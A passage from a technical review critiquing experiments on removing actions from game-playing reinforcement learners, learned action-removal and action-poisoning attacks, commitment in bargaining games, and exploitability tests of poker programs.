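| DQN | falling to 0.01 | −0.995 | −0.994 |

A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table of estimates with a neural network. Kujur reports that collapse "intensifies under function approximation", but under the formula, reduced exploration is a simpler explanation, and Kujur also attributes the deeper loss to it. DQN normally reduced its exploration rate, ε, to 1%. When Kujur held ε at 0.15, the loss was no deeper than with the table.

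Kujur also removed heads from the first player in matching pennies. An opponent with ε = 0.15 should then win 92.5% of rounds and lose 7.5%, giving the first player an average payoff of −0.85. Kujur measured −0.851.

These agreements are good evidence that the opponents had learned the best response. They also mean that the opponents' random moves, made only to help the program learn, slightly reduced the restricted player's losses. An opponent that stopped making these moves after training would take the full chip every hand.

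### Learners that took only half a chip

Kujur reports that all four additional algorithms tested collapsed when the first player could only check and fold, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests.

SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, also reached −0.927. The two algorithms differ in which estimate of the next decision they learn from. In Kuhn poker the second player acts only once per hand, so there is no next decision. The two algorithms are therefore equivalent here, and SARSA's result is hardly independent confirmation of Q-learning's.

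The other three took about half as much from the restricted player. The payoff was −0.500 with PPO and also with REINFORCE, a simpler policy gradient method. It was −0.505 with neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), which learns a best response while keeping a running average of its own past play. (Kujur used a version with tables instead of neural networks.)

Kujur argues that under PPO and REINFORCE, the opponent can exploit the first player only to a limited extent because a softmax policy never gives any action a probability of exactly zero. But that probability can be very close to zero. If the logit for betting exceeds the logit for checking by 5, the opponent already bets 99.3% of the time, so softmax does not explain why the loss should stop at one half.

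An opponent that had learned nothing would produce the same figure. If the second player picks its action at random, b and q are both 1/2, and the payoff is exactly −0.5. Other strategies would also give this average, such as betting three-quarters of jacks and no queens, but it would be odd for three different algorithms to produce the same number that way.

Kujur's companion paper, *When Actions Disappear*, reports that with NFSP the first player averaged +0.12 chips per hand in ordinary Kuhn poker, before any actions were removed. Optimal play gives −0.056. If both players act at random, they are equally likely to win a showdown, so only folds affect the average. The first player wins a chip when the second player folds to a bet, in 1/4 of hands, and loses one by folding to a bet, in 1/8 of hands. The first player's average is then +0.125, so NFSP may have been playing almost at random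 from the start.

PPO did much better in the companion paper, where the first player's average fell from −0.05 before the removal to −0.85 once an attacker chose which actions to remove. A random second player could not have caused that loss, because even the worst possible first player averages −2/3 against a random opponent. PPO can therefore learn to exploit a restricted player, and the −0.500 in the earlier trial probably reflects poor learning.

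The only solid evidence for near-total loss in Kuhn poker therefore comes from Q-learning and DQN. Both estimate the value of each action and usually choose the action with the highest estimate.

### How quickly the loss arrives and goes away

Kujur writes that Q-learning converged within an average of four episodes, but does not define convergence, and four hands seem far too few. Before the removal, a competent second player checks a queen after the first player checks. A Q-learner has to bet the queen at random to discover that doing so has become profitable. It holds a queen in a third of hands and bets it at random in 7.5% of those, so the first such bet takes 40 hands on average. It may need several such bets before its estimate for betting exceeds its estimate for checking.

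Four hands are also too few to measure a change. Against the old optimal opponent, a player who can only check and fold loses 61% of hands, and so loses four in a row about 14% of the time. The change probably took tens or hundreds of hands, which is still fast in a run of 20,000.

In another set of trials, Kujur restored the missing actions after 15,000 episodes. The first player averaged −0.035 before the actions were removed, −0.927 while they were missing, and −0.025 after they were restored. The loss therefore lasted only as long as the restriction. Kujur again gives a recovery time of four episodes.

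A quick recovery is more plausible than a quick collapse, because the first player's payoff can improve before the opponent learns anything. The table still holds the old estimates for betting and calling, since the learner could not update them while those actions were missing. An opponent that has learned to bet every hand is also easy to exploit. If the first player immediately returned to the simplest optimal strategy, it would average +1/9 of a chip per hand until the opponent began betting less often.

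Larger programs may recover less easily. Kujur cautions that a neural network's stored knowledge could deteriorate during the collapse. This could happen, for example, through the suppression of valid actions, which Zabounidis and colleagues found in unmasked training.

### Counting the decisions that remain

To explain the results, Kujur defines contingent action capacity (CAC) as the number of reachable information sets at which a player still has more than one action. The weighted version, CAC_w, gives more importance to decisions that come up often:

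CAC_w = sum of ρ(h) over every information set h with at least two actions left.

Here ρ(h) is the reach of h. Kujur claims that self-play collapses when CAC_w is zero, and that a single remaining decision with positive reach is enough to prevent the collapse.

For Kuhn poker, Kujur reports a CAC of 2 with all actions, 1 without the opening bet and 0 without any bets or calls. Under the definition, these should be 6, 3 and 0, because the first player can hold any of three cards at each of two decision points. Kujur evidently counted the decision points and ignored the cards. The corresponding values of CAC_w are 1.473, 0.473 and 0. The opening decision adds 1 because it comes up in every hand, and the choice between calling and folding adds 0.473 because it comes up in an estimated 47% of hands.

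The supporting proposition concerns a player who keeps one decision with reach ρ. If v* is what the player can earn from that decision onwards and v_forced is what forced play earns elsewhere, then

value of the restricted game ≥ ρ × v* + (1 − ρ) × v_forced.

Kujur gives the benefit of the decision as ρ × (v* − v_forced), which is proportional to how often the decision comes up. According to the proof, every hand of Kuhn poker reaches the retained decision, which contradicts the measured 47%.

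A larger difficulty is that the opponent controls how often the first player can call by deciding when to bet. Suppose the first player cannot open with a bet but can still call. If both sides play optimally, the opponent bets in 4/9 of hands, and the first player averages −0.625 chips in those hands and +0.4 in the rest. Without the call, the opponent would bet every time and the first player would lose 1 chip in every hand. The call therefore gains 4/9 × 0.375 = 0.17 chips per hand from hands in which the opponent bets, and 5/9 × 1.4 = 0.78, more than four-fifths of the total, from hands in which the opponent checks and the first player never has to decide whether to call.

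The claim about a threshold also fails when we compare players who must always check first but differ in what they can do after a bet.

| What the first player does after a bet | Decisions left | Payoff against a best response |
|---|---|---|
| Must call with the jack and fold the queen and king | 0 | −4/3 |
| Must fold every card | 0 | −1 |
| Must call with every card | 0 | −1/3 |
| Must call with the king and fold the others | 0 | −1/6 |
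| Can call or fold with the jack, must fold the others | 1 | −1 |
| Can call or fold with any card | 3 | −1/18 |

A player with no decisions can lose as little as 1/6 of a chip per hand if the fixed actions are to call with the king and fold everything else, which is a reasonable way to play. A player who can choose only what to do with the jack loses a whole chip per hand, even though that decision comes up in a third of hands. The loss depends more on how good the remaining actions are than on whether the player can choose between them.

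Kujur's proposition excludes worthless choices like the jack's call, but in the summary that follows, Kujur writes that any retained decision with positive reach prevents collapse.

Kujur's later experiments suggest the same. *When Actions Disappear* removed an action at five of the first player's six information sets in Kuhn poker, leaving one decision. The first player then averaged −0.72 when a trained attacker chose the removals and −0.66 when they were random. The paper describes CAC_w as "necessary but not sufficient" for explaining collapse, but the example of the player who must call with the king shows that losing every decision need not be disastrous.

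The apparent jump in the original experiment comes from the choice of conditions. Kujur compared a restriction that causes no loss under optimal play with one that takes away everything, and tested nothing in between. Intermediate conditions would include letting a player call with only the queen, or in only some of the hands.

Another trial was meant to test the effect of reach, but raising ε from 0.05 to 0.5 increased the reach of the retained decision only from 0.464 to 0.517. The payoff stayed between −0.049 and −0.092, which is little evidence of what would happen if the decision were rarely reached.

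### Larger games

Leduc hold'em, a six-card game with two rounds of betting, better shows what happens when a player keeps several useful actions. After Kujur removed raises, the first player could still fold, check and call. Its payoff was −0.252, compared with −0.087 in the full game. Giving up every hand would lose the 1-chip ante, so the payoff fell about 18% of the way from the full game's value to that loss. In a twelve-card version the payoff was −0.185, about 10% of the way.

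Both results look more like moderate losses, although Kujur lists them as collapses. There should have been no collapse under Kujur's own rule, because the player still had real decisions to make.

The opponents in these trials were also far from best responses. The learner's exploitability in Leduc, averaged over the two seats, was 1.63 chips per hand before the removal and 1.93 afterwards. Even with all its actions available, the learner was more exploitable than a player who folds every hand, whose exploitability is 1. A stronger opponent might have taken much more than 0.252 chips from the restricted player.

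Liar's Dice raises similar doubts. Each player rolls a die in secret, and the players take turns making higher and higher claims about how many dice show a particular face. A player can instead challenge the last claim, and wins if it was false. The winner gets 1 point and the loser gets −1. When both players play optimally, the first player averages −0.076.

When Kujur removed every claim, so that the first player could only challenge, the first player's payoff was −0.032. When Kujur instead made that player take the lowest legal action every time, the payoff fell to −0.524, about halfway between the value of the game and the payoff for losing every time.

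Kujur explains this by saying that a player who can only challenge can still choose when to do so, but the player has no choice wherever a challenge is the only legal action. A more likely reason is that challenges are often good moves, especially against an opponent who has to keep raising its claims, whereas a player who mechanically makes the lowest claim is easy to predict.

The opponent may also have had too little practice. This version of Liar's Dice has 24,576 information sets, and the programs played only about 10,000 games after the removal. A larger version, with two dice per player and more than 200,000 information sets, showed no collapse with DQN either (+0.008). Neither result rules out a heavy loss to an opponent that trains for longer. An opponent facing a player who always takes the lowest action has far less to learn, because that player's moves lead to fewer positions.

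### Games with shared interests

Kujur also removed actions in games where both players can gain or lose together, and found no collapse in any of them.

The coordination game has ten rounds. A random target appears, each player picks one of three actions, and both earn 1 point if both match the target. Restricting the first player to one action lowered the average score from 1.57 to 1.44.

The programs had not learned the game well enough for that small drop to mean much. Two players who guess at random both match the target in one round out of nine, for an average of 1.11 points, while a perfect team would score 10. If one player can take only a single action, the best possible average score is 10/3, so a perfect team would lose two-thirds of its points. The partner has no reason to make that loss worse, since it shares the score.

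In the negotiation game, one player proposes one of eleven offers and the other accepts or rejects it. Restricting the proposer to a single offer made the outcome worse, and the responder rejected more often, though not always. Allowing three offers reversed the decline. Kujur gives the three offers a CAC of 3, although the proposer still makes only one decision. A responder who rejects an offer normally loses its own share too, so it has less to gain from exploiting the restriction than a poker player does.

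In the prisoner's dilemma, the effect of removing an action depends heavily on which action is removed. Each player can cooperate or defect. *Changing the Game* (2026), which studies how institutions can move people out of bad habits, uses payoffs of 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator earns 0. Each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and earn 1.

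Kujur removed "cooperate" from the first player in a repeated version of the game, and that player still averaged +1.12. The restriction only forced it to defect, which a self-interested player tends to do anyway. *Changing the Game* considers an institution that removes "defect" from both players, so they have to cooperate and each earns 3 instead of 1.

### Gaining from a lost action

A player can even benefit from a restriction that applies to nobody else. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) describes two countries that both want control of a newly navigable sea passage. Apart from options that neither would choose, each country can either announce its claim or send its navy. This is a form of Chicken, like the contest between the two drivers. Each cell lists country A's payoff first and country B's second.

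| | B announces | B sends its navy |
|---|---|---|
| A announces | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| A sends its navy | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

If neither country knows what the other will do, both can randomize. When each sends its navy with probability 3/13, neither can gain by changing its strategy, and each averages 20/13, or about 1.54.

Now suppose country A can no longer announce and has to send its navy. If B keeps its old strategy, A still averages 5 × 10/13 − 10 × 3/13 ≈ 1.54, so the restriction loss is zero, as it was for the queen's call in Kuhn poker. But when B adapts, it announces every time, because a payoff of 0 is better than the −10 it would get from a war. This raises A's payoff to 5, a gain of about 3.46, whereas the opponent's adaptation in poker cost the player money.

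The result depends on which action A loses. If A lost its navy instead, B would send its navy every time and A would earn 0. If both countries could only send their navies, each would lose 10.

The economist Thomas Schelling made this kind of advantage a central subject in the study of bargaining. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000, so the seller can only take $16,000 or lose the sale.

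This kind of commitment works only if the seller knows about the bet and the buyer can't get out of it. Schelling points out that the seller could offer the third party a little money to cancel it. If the seller has already made a similar commitment to accept no less than $19,000, there is no sale. The same can happen when both sides commit by letter before hearing from each other. A learning opponent could discover a restriction from its own results, without an announcement, but in the sea passage game both countries would suffer some wars while it learned.

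Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, emphasizes that many such games have several equilibria, meaning combinations of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. The sea passage game has three: A sends its navy and B announces, B sends its navy and A announces, or both randomize. Taking "announce" away from A leaves only the equilibrium that A likes best. A player can't gain this way in a zero-sum game, because all of its equilibria give that player the same payoff.

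In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, giving up an action alone does not help. A player who gives up "defect" earns 0 because the other player still defects, which now earns 4. *Disarmament Games* (Deng and Conitzer, 2017) shows that this can change when each player also has a "painful" action that holds a defector to 0.5.

1. The first player gives up "defect". If the other player still defects, the first player's best reply is the painful option, and both earn 0.5.
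2. The second player would rather have 3 than 0.5, and so gives up "defect" as well.
3. Cooperation is now the best action for both players, and each earns 3.

The painful option makes the first step safe enough to take, even though neither player ends up using it.

Without such an option, the players can disarm gradually by lowering the highest probability with which each may defect. If they knew which reduction was the last, the player due to make it would refuse, and the players would then refuse each earlier reduction too. Deng and Conitzer therefore let chance decide after each step whether the disarmament ends. With a 10% chance of ending each time, a player can safely cut its limit by up to 63% in one step. As the chance of ending shrinks, the expected payoff approaches the 3 points of full cooperation.

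Sauerberg and Oesterheld look for sets of actions that players could give up with a guarantee that nobody ends up worse off, under mild assumptions about how people play. They prove that deciding whether such a set exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

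## Attackers that choose which actions to remove

In most of the experiments so far, the experimenter decided in advance which actions to remove. An attacker can instead search for the removals that do the most harm. In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur trains a program to do this against a player that is still learning. In larger poker games, the player ends up losing two to three times as much as it would by folding every hand. Yet exact calculations for Kuhn poker show that the attacker often misses the most harmful removals.

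### Blocking a plan

Earlier work on this problem dealt with planning programs, which search for the best sequence of actions to reach a goal. In *Adversarial Planning*, Vie, Sheatsley and colleagues (2022) removed actions from route-finding tasks in a maze of 15 by 15 squares. Removing one action made the route longer or the goal unreachable in 66.9% of the tasks, and removing two did so in 82.7%. Among some tasks from an international planning competition, removing three of more than 500 actions left 70% with no solution.

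A defender can also remove actions. A network administrator who patches a security hole takes an action away from intruders, who then look for another way in. In *Plan Interdiction Games*, Vorobeychik and Pritchard (2018) argue that the administrator should work out the intruder's best remaining plan for each possible set of patches, not just block attacks that have already happened. In one of their examples, the best set of patches leaves a low-value target open because closing every route would cost more than it saves.

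Both problems have two levels, because whoever removes the actions must anticipate how the agent that loses them will replan. In a game, that agent's opponent also replans.

### Training the attacker

Kujur calls the restricted player the victim. A mask specifies which actions the victim keeps at each of its information sets. The mask must leave at least one action everywhere, and it can remove actions at no more than k information sets, which is the attacker's budget. The two levels are:

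- the victim learns the policy that earns the most under the mask;
- the attacker learns the mask, within its budget, that makes those earnings as low as possible.

If the opponent adapts fully, the victim can earn at most the value of the restricted game. The attacker's ideal mask is therefore the one that minimizes this value.

The victim and its opponent play 500 hands under the current mask, then the attacker makes one update, and the cycle repeats 20 to 25 times. The attacker learns by REINFORCE, with the victim's losses as its reward. It normally removes one action at each information set it masks, which leaves the victim only one action there in Kuhn poker and usually two in Leduc hold'em.

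### Losing more than the ante

The largest trials used versions of Leduc hold'em with 3 to 20 card ranks. The victim was a DQN, and the attacker was also a neural network. The table gives the victim's average payoff in chips per hand over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals for the learned attack.

| Victim's information sets | No removal | Random removal | Learned removal |
|---|---|---|---|
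| About 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 ± 0.47 |
| 389 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 ± 0.23 |
| 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 ± 0.23 |
| 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 ± 0.15 |

A player who folds every hand loses only the 1-chip ante. The victim lost two to three times as much, so either the masks often blocked folding or the victim failed to learn to fold. The loss is catastrophic in the sense that it is worse than giving up. Because the victim usually still had a choice to make, this is further evidence against the rule that one remaining decision prevents collapse.

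According to Kujur, learned removal was 2.2 times as damaging as random removal in the smallest game and 4.8 times as damaging in the largest. These figures are ratios of final payoffs. If damage is instead measured as the drop from the victim's payoff before the attack, the ratios are 2.3, 5.8, 6.0 and 5.4 from the smallest game to the largest, so the learned attack's advantage rose sharply between the first two games and then stayed roughly level. The rise came mostly from random removal, which lowered the victim's payoff less than half as much in the second game as in the first, while learned removal lowered it only slightly more in the second game.

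The victim's algorithm also matters. In the game with 389 information sets, a version of NFSP with neural networks fell from −0.13 to −1.89 under the learned attack and to −0.89 under random removal. The drop under the learned attack was 2.3 times as large as under random removal, compared with 5.8 times for the DQN.

### Choosing the state or choosing the action

To test whether a learned mask does more harm only because it covers more of the game, Kujur compared learned and random masks of equal size, about 65 information sets each, in ordinary Leduc with a Q-learning victim. The victim averaged −2.32 ± 0.36 under the learned mask and −1.03 ± 0.24 under the random one.

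Kujur concludes that the attacker's advantage comes from which states it targets. But in a related trial, the victim encountered only 71 to 74 information sets in total. If the same was true here, any two masks of this size must share at least 56 information sets, so much of the advantage probably came from which action the attacker removed at each one, such as a fold with a weak hand.

The attacker in these trials could see the victim's private card, and it reduced the victim's payoff to −2.30 ± 0.39. An attacker that saw only the betting and the public card reduced the payoff to −1.71 ± 0.58, which was still lower than the −0.98 ± 0.08 under random removal. The ranges for the two attackers overlap, so the benefit of seeing the private card is uncertain.

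### Two games on a grid

Kujur also tested the attack in two games without hidden cards. In the first, the victim tries to reach a goal on a 5-by-5 grid while a predator tries to intercept it. Scores run from −1 to 1.

| Removal | Victim's average score |
|---|---|
| None | +0.70 ± 0.01 |
| "Up", everywhere | +0.71 ± 0.10 |
| Random | +0.04 ± 0.18 |
| Learned | −0.58 ± 0.03 |

Removing "up" everywhere made no measurable difference, because the victim could take another route. The learned attack removed different moves in different places, so it could also block those detours.

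The second game is weaker evidence. Two players compete to collect four resources, and the victim's score is the difference between their totals. On a scale from −4 to 4, the learned attack reduced this score by 0.13 and random removal reduced it by 0.10. Removing "up" everywhere raised the score by 0.32, a bigger change than either attack made. Losing an action can't raise the value of a zero-sum game for the player who loses it, so the players must have been some way from optimal play, which is unsurprising given that they had 18,604 states to learn about.

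### How much of the loss is due to the mask

A trial in Leduc separates the immediate effect of a mask from its effect as learning continues. Without a mask, a Q-learning victim averaged +0.05 chips per hand. When Kujur applied a mask only during evaluation, so nobody could adapt, the average fell to −0.58 ± 0.18. When training continued under the mask, it fell to −2.65 ± 0.30. More than three-quarters of the loss therefore appeared only after further learning, probably because the opponent adapted.

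Victims trained from scratch under the final mask did no better (−2.71 ± 0.26), so the loss did not come from behavior left over from earlier training.

In Kuhn poker, the pattern seems to be the opposite. The victim averaged −0.975 ± 0.09 in self-play and −0.841 ± 0.36 against an opponent that Kujur froze before the attack, which suggests that the mask alone caused most of the loss. But in the earlier trials, where the first player could only check and fold, Kujur measured just −0.228 against a fixed opponent and −0.926 in self-play.

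One of the learned masks shows why the two restrictions differ. It makes the victim check and then call a bet with the jack, bet with the queen, and check and then fold to a bet with the king. This covers five of the victim's six information sets. The sixth, where the victim holds the queen and faces a bet after checking, never comes up because the victim always bets with the queen.

| Victim | Opponent | Old optimal opponent | Best response |
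|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | −1 | −2 |
| Jack | King | −2 | −2 |
| Queen | Jack | +1 | +1 |
| Queen | King | −2 | −2 |
| King | Jack | +1/3 | −1 |
| King | Queen | +1 | −1 |
| Average | | −4/9 | −7/6 |

Against a best response, the victim loses 7/6 of a chip per hand, which is more than it would lose by folding every time. Having to call with the jack loses 2 extra chips over the six deals, and betting with the queen wins back 1 of them. The calls and bets lose chips to any competent opponent who holds the king, whereas a player who only checks and folds loses the most to an opponent who has learned to bluff.

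The exact figures also cast doubt on how much of the damage the mask does by itself, because the measured amount depends on which opponent the experimenter freezes. This mask has a restriction loss of 7/18 of a chip against the old optimal opponent and an adaptation loss of 13/18. No mask can push the payoff below −4/9 against that opponent, so a result of −0.841 means that the frozen opponents were not playing optimally. They were Q-learners, which cannot mix their actions in chosen proportions, so some may have bluffed with every jack and others with none. The wide margin of error fits this explanation.

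The self-play result agrees better with the theory. An opponent that plays a best response but chooses at random 15% of the time would hold the victim to −25/24, or −1.042. When Kujur trained a mask against one victim and applied it to new victims, the new victims averaged −1.032 ± 0.009. Masks trained separately for each victim did slightly less harm, at −0.872 ± 0.134. A mask would transfer like this if it exploited a weakness of the game itself rather than of one learner's policy.

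Kujur also reports that victims do not recover with more training. In the Leduc game with 389 information sets, their performance showed no upward trend over 15,000 further hands under a fixed mask. But we don't know the value of that restricted game, so we can't tell whether the victims had failed to learn or were already doing as well as they could.

### When random removal does more harm

A limited budget tests the attacker's choices better, because the attacker can't mask everything. The table shows the victim's payoff in Kuhn poker as the budget grows. The measured results are averages over ten runs, and the last column gives the lowest value any mask of that size can produce.

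| Information sets masked | Learned removal | Random removal | Worst possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.02 ± 0.07 | −0.02 ± 0.07 | −0.06 |
| 1 | −0.21 ± 0.07 | −0.02 ± 0.07 | −0.28 |
| 2 | −0.24 ± 0.07 | −0.10 ± 0.06 | −0.67 |
| 3 | −0.25 ± 0.04 | −0.21 ± 0.03 | −1.00 |
| 4 | −0.28 ± 0.04 | −0.41 ± 0.04 | −1.17 |
| 5 | −0.72 ± 0.21 | −0.66 ± 0.01 | −1.33 |
| 6 | −0.98 ± 0.07 | −0.92 ± 0.00 | −1.33 |

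The learned attack came close to the worst possible result when it could mask one information set, but fell far short of it when it could mask two to five. With four, it did less harm than random removal.

The way Kujur enforced the budget probably explains much of this. The attacker learned a removal for every information set, and the program then applied only the k most confident removals. Confidence measures how sure the attacker is about which action to remove, not how much harm the removal does. In the mask described above, the two most confident removals make the victim check and call with the jack. These alone reduce the value of the game to −2/9, close to the measured −0.24. Making the victim check and fold with the king would have reduced it to −2/3.

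The random removals were also apparently only partly random, because the program chose the information sets at random but always removed the bet or call. At six information sets, the payoff of −0.92 hardly varied between runs and is what a player who can only check and fold would earn against an opponent with 15% randomness. Averaged over every possible choice of information sets, always removing the bet or call gives −0.41 for four sets and −0.67 for five against a best response, almost exactly the measured results. This rule is a reasonable attack in Kuhn poker, so it is harder to beat than removing actions at random would be.

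### Estimating the damage in advance

Attackers need a way to compare removals without training a new victim for each one. Kujur estimates the damage from masking an information set h as

damage ≈ ρ(h) × δ(h).

Here ρ(h) is the reach of h, and δ(h) is the value gap, the difference in expected payoff between the victim's best action at h and the action the mask leaves available. If the victim holds the king and faces a bluff, calling wins 2 chips and folding loses 1, so the value gap is 3. For a mask that covers several information sets, Kujur adds up the estimates. An older attack in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) uses a similar idea and strikes only when the agent strongly prefers one action to another.

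The estimate leads to a refinement of CAC_w, the measure that weights each remaining decision by its reach:

CAC_v = sum of ρ(h) × δ(h) over every information set h with at least two actions left.

If play reaches two decisions equally often, the one with more at stake now counts for more. In the Kuhn poker trials, CAC_v's correlation with the victim's payoff was 0.81, compared with 0.77 for CAC_w, a small improvement.

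The table compares the estimated loss with the actual loss, calculated exactly, for five ways of masking a single information set in full Kuhn poker, and shows where the estimate is wrong. The estimates assume that both players start from optimal strategies and that the first player always opens with a check. The actual loss is the drop in the value of the game.

| Restriction on the first player | Estimated damage | Actual loss |
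|---|---|---|
| Must open with a bet on the jack | 0 | 2/9 |
| Must call a bet with the jack | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Must open with a bet on the queen | 1/18 | 1/18 |
| Must fold the queen to a bet | 0 | 1/36 |
| Must fold the king to a bet | 1/6 | 0 |

The most harmful restriction, removing the first player's option to check a jack, has an estimated damage of zero. An optimal opponent calls an opening bet with every king and one queen in three, so betting the jack loses 1 chip on average, the same as checking and folding. But if the first player bets every jack, the opponent can learn to call with every queen. The value gap leaves out the loss from this adaptation, as it does for the queen's call.

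The tie arises because some optimal strategies in Kuhn poker open with a bet up to a third of the time when holding a jack. *Breaking 1/ε Barrier in Quantum Zero-Sum Games* (2025) includes a short proof that the same tie holds for every action used in at least one optimal strategy, so a gap measured at equilibrium cannot rank these actions.

The king's fold shows the opposite error. Kujur presents reach times value gap as a lower bound on the loss from a single mask, but here it gives 1/6 when the actual loss is zero. The first player can avoid any loss by opening with a bet on every king, which is part of an optimal strategy.

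Adding up estimates can fail for the same reason. Kasiviswanathan and Pan, in *Matrix Interdiction Problem*, consider a smuggler who chooses the border crossing with the best chance of success for each journey. If two crossings are equally good, securing only one makes no difference, but securing both can stop the smuggler. They prove that it is NP-hard to choose the best k crossings to secure, or even to get reasonably close to the best choice. Kujur likewise describes finding the best mask as NP-hard in general.

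Kuhn poker has only 729 possible masks, so an attacker could check them all. Kujur instead tested a shortcut that picks the three information sets with the highest estimated damage and removes the victim's top-rated action at each. The victim's payoff fell to −0.29 ± 0.09, compared with −0.22 ± 0.02 for the learned attack and −0.19 ± 0.06 for random removal in the same trial. The differences are small relative to the margins of error.

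Kujur calculated the estimates from what the victim had learned, but the information sets that repeatedly ranked highest were the three with nonzero estimates in the table. If the victim must call with the jack, open by betting the queen, and fold the king to a bet, the value of the game is −1/3, close to the measured result. Restricting a different three would have reduced the value to −1, by forcing the victim to open by betting the jack and to check and then fold the king. The estimate misses this attack because it puts the jack's bet at zero and doesn't account for how much worse folding the king becomes when the player can't bet it first.

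### Removing an action or replacing it

Kujur reports that removing actions is four times as harmful as perturbing them. To perturb actions, a second attacker let the victim choose freely and then replaced some of its choices with other legal actions. Both attackers had the same information and amount of training. Over ten runs of Kuhn poker, the victim averaged −0.02 ± 0.07 without an attack, −0.24 ± 0.09 with replacement and −1.01 ± 0.09 with removal.

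The measured gap between the two kinds of attack must come from limits on the replacement attacker or from how it learned. An attacker that can replace every action can reproduce any removal, for instance by turning every bet into a check, and the opponent can exploit the result in the same way. With no limit on replacement, the worst outcome in Kuhn poker is −4/3 for both attacks.

Liu and Lai (2021), in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, describe one way that replacing actions can fail as an attack. An attacker that wants the agent to adopt a target policy could swap the agent's best action with the target action, so that choosing either one produces the other. The agent would learn to choose the target action, but its expected reward would not fall, because the environment would still receive the best action. In Kuhn poker, each decision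 has only two actions, so if Kujur's replacement attacker decided whether to interfere without considering the victim's choice, it could only swap the two actions or leave them alone. A victim that kept learning could undo a consistent swap by choosing the opposite action.

Liu and Lai's better attack does nothing when the agent chooses the target action. When the agent chooses any other action, the attacker substitutes the worst action with probability α and the target action otherwise. If α is 0, every choice leads to the target action, which has the same effect as removing all the others. But the agent then has no reason to prefer the target action, so the attacker may have to keep interfering indefinitely. If α is above 0, other choices bring less reward on average, and the agent learns to choose the target action on its own. Liu and Lai prove that the number of interventions then grows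 more slowly than the number of steps, as long as the target policy is not the worst one possible.

Removal may still be the easier attack to carry out. An attacker only has to disable a software function once, but has to intercept actions one by one to replace them. The fourfold gap in Kujur's trial doesn't measure this difference in effort and access. A fairer test would let both attackers interfere with the same share of decisions and compare the most harmful attack available to each.

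## Poker and Go programs against opponents built to beat them

In Kuhn poker, we can calculate the best response to any strategy exactly, but full-size games are far too big for that. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, and Go has about 10¹⁷⁰. Researchers instead build an opponent to beat one particular program and measure how much that opponent wins. Such opponents have won heavily against leading poker programs and against a Go program far stronger than any human.

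### Planning with a few bet sizes

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and five public cards follow in three stages. Players bet before the first stage and after each one. In the no-limit version, they can bet any whole number of the chips they have left. In computer competitions, each player starts every hand with 20,000 chips, or 200 big blinds.

For years, the standard way to build a poker program was to solve a smaller version of the game in advance. Designers grouped similar hands so that the program would play them alike, and they allowed only a few bet sizes, usually fixed fractions of the pot. Limiting the bets this way is called action abstraction.

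An opponent can bet any amount, so a poker program has to translate each bet into a size it has planned for. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) gives the example of a 12,000-chip bet when the closest planned sizes are 10,000 and 15,000. Suppose the pot held 10,000 before the bet and no more betting follows. Calling costs 12,000 to win 22,000, which is profitable with any hand that wins more than about 35% of the time. Against a bet of 15,000 the threshold would be 37.5%, so a program that treats the bet as 15,000 folds some hands it should call with.

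The errors grow when the planned bet sizes are far apart. A program that treats a bet of three times the pot as a pot-sized bet calls with hands that win a third of the time, when it needs to win 43% of the time to break even. Soft translation, which blends the strategies for the two nearest sizes, only partly solves the problem.

Action abstraction therefore restricts both the program's own actions and the opponent actions its strategy accounts for. Waugh and colleagues found in Leduc hold'em that failing to account for the opponent's bets can harm a program far more than having few bets of its own.

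### How local best response works

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced a cheap test of how much a poker program can lose. Their method, local best response, plays against the program and needs to know how likely the program is to take each action with each possible hand. It works as follows:

1. At the start, treat all the private hands the program could hold as equally likely. There are 1,326 two-card hands, minus those that contain a card the tester holds.
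2. After each of the program's actions, multiply the probability of each hand by the probability that the program would take that action with it. Then rescale the results to add up to 1.
3. Calculate w, the tester's chance of winning if nobody bets again.
4. If the pot is P and calling costs c, value a call at wP − (1 − w)c. Folding is worth 0.
5. For each possible bet of size a, calculate the probability f that the program folds and the chance w′ of beating the hands that don't fold. The bet is worth fP + (1 − f)[w′(P + a) − (1 − w′)(c + a)].
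6. Take the most valuable action, or fold if none is worth more than 0.

For example, suppose the pot is 100, there is no bet to call, and the tester wins 40% of the time. Checking is worth 40. Suppose also that the program would fold 60% of its hands to a bet of 100, and that the tester would win 20% of the time against the rest. Betting is then worth 60 + 0.4 × (0.2 × 200 − 0.8 × 100) = 44, so the tester bets.

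The tester follows the rules and can't see the program's cards, so on average it can't win more than a best response would. The value of the game is zero when players alternate seats, so the tester's average winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

The bound can be loose because local best response looks only one action ahead. Against a player who always calls, a best response waits for all the public cards and then bets everything if it is more likely to win than lose. This earns about 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response earned only 34 because it went all-in too early, but 49 when Lisý and Bowling made it wait until the last two betting rounds.

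### Close matches, huge weaknesses

Poker researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb). A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb on average (1,000 as the big blind and 500 as the small blind). Professionals consider a win rate of 50 mbb substantial.

The top three programs in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition differed by less than 24 mbb in their matches against each other. Lisý and Bowling tested the second and third, Slumbot and Act1, along with two older programs called Hyperborean, and a program that did not group cards. The table shows how much local best response won, in mbb per hand, with different sets of actions. When it could bet, it did so only in the last two rounds.

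| Program | Fold and call only | Plus pot-sized and all-in bets | Plus many other bet sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (2013) | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean (2014) | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot (2016) | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
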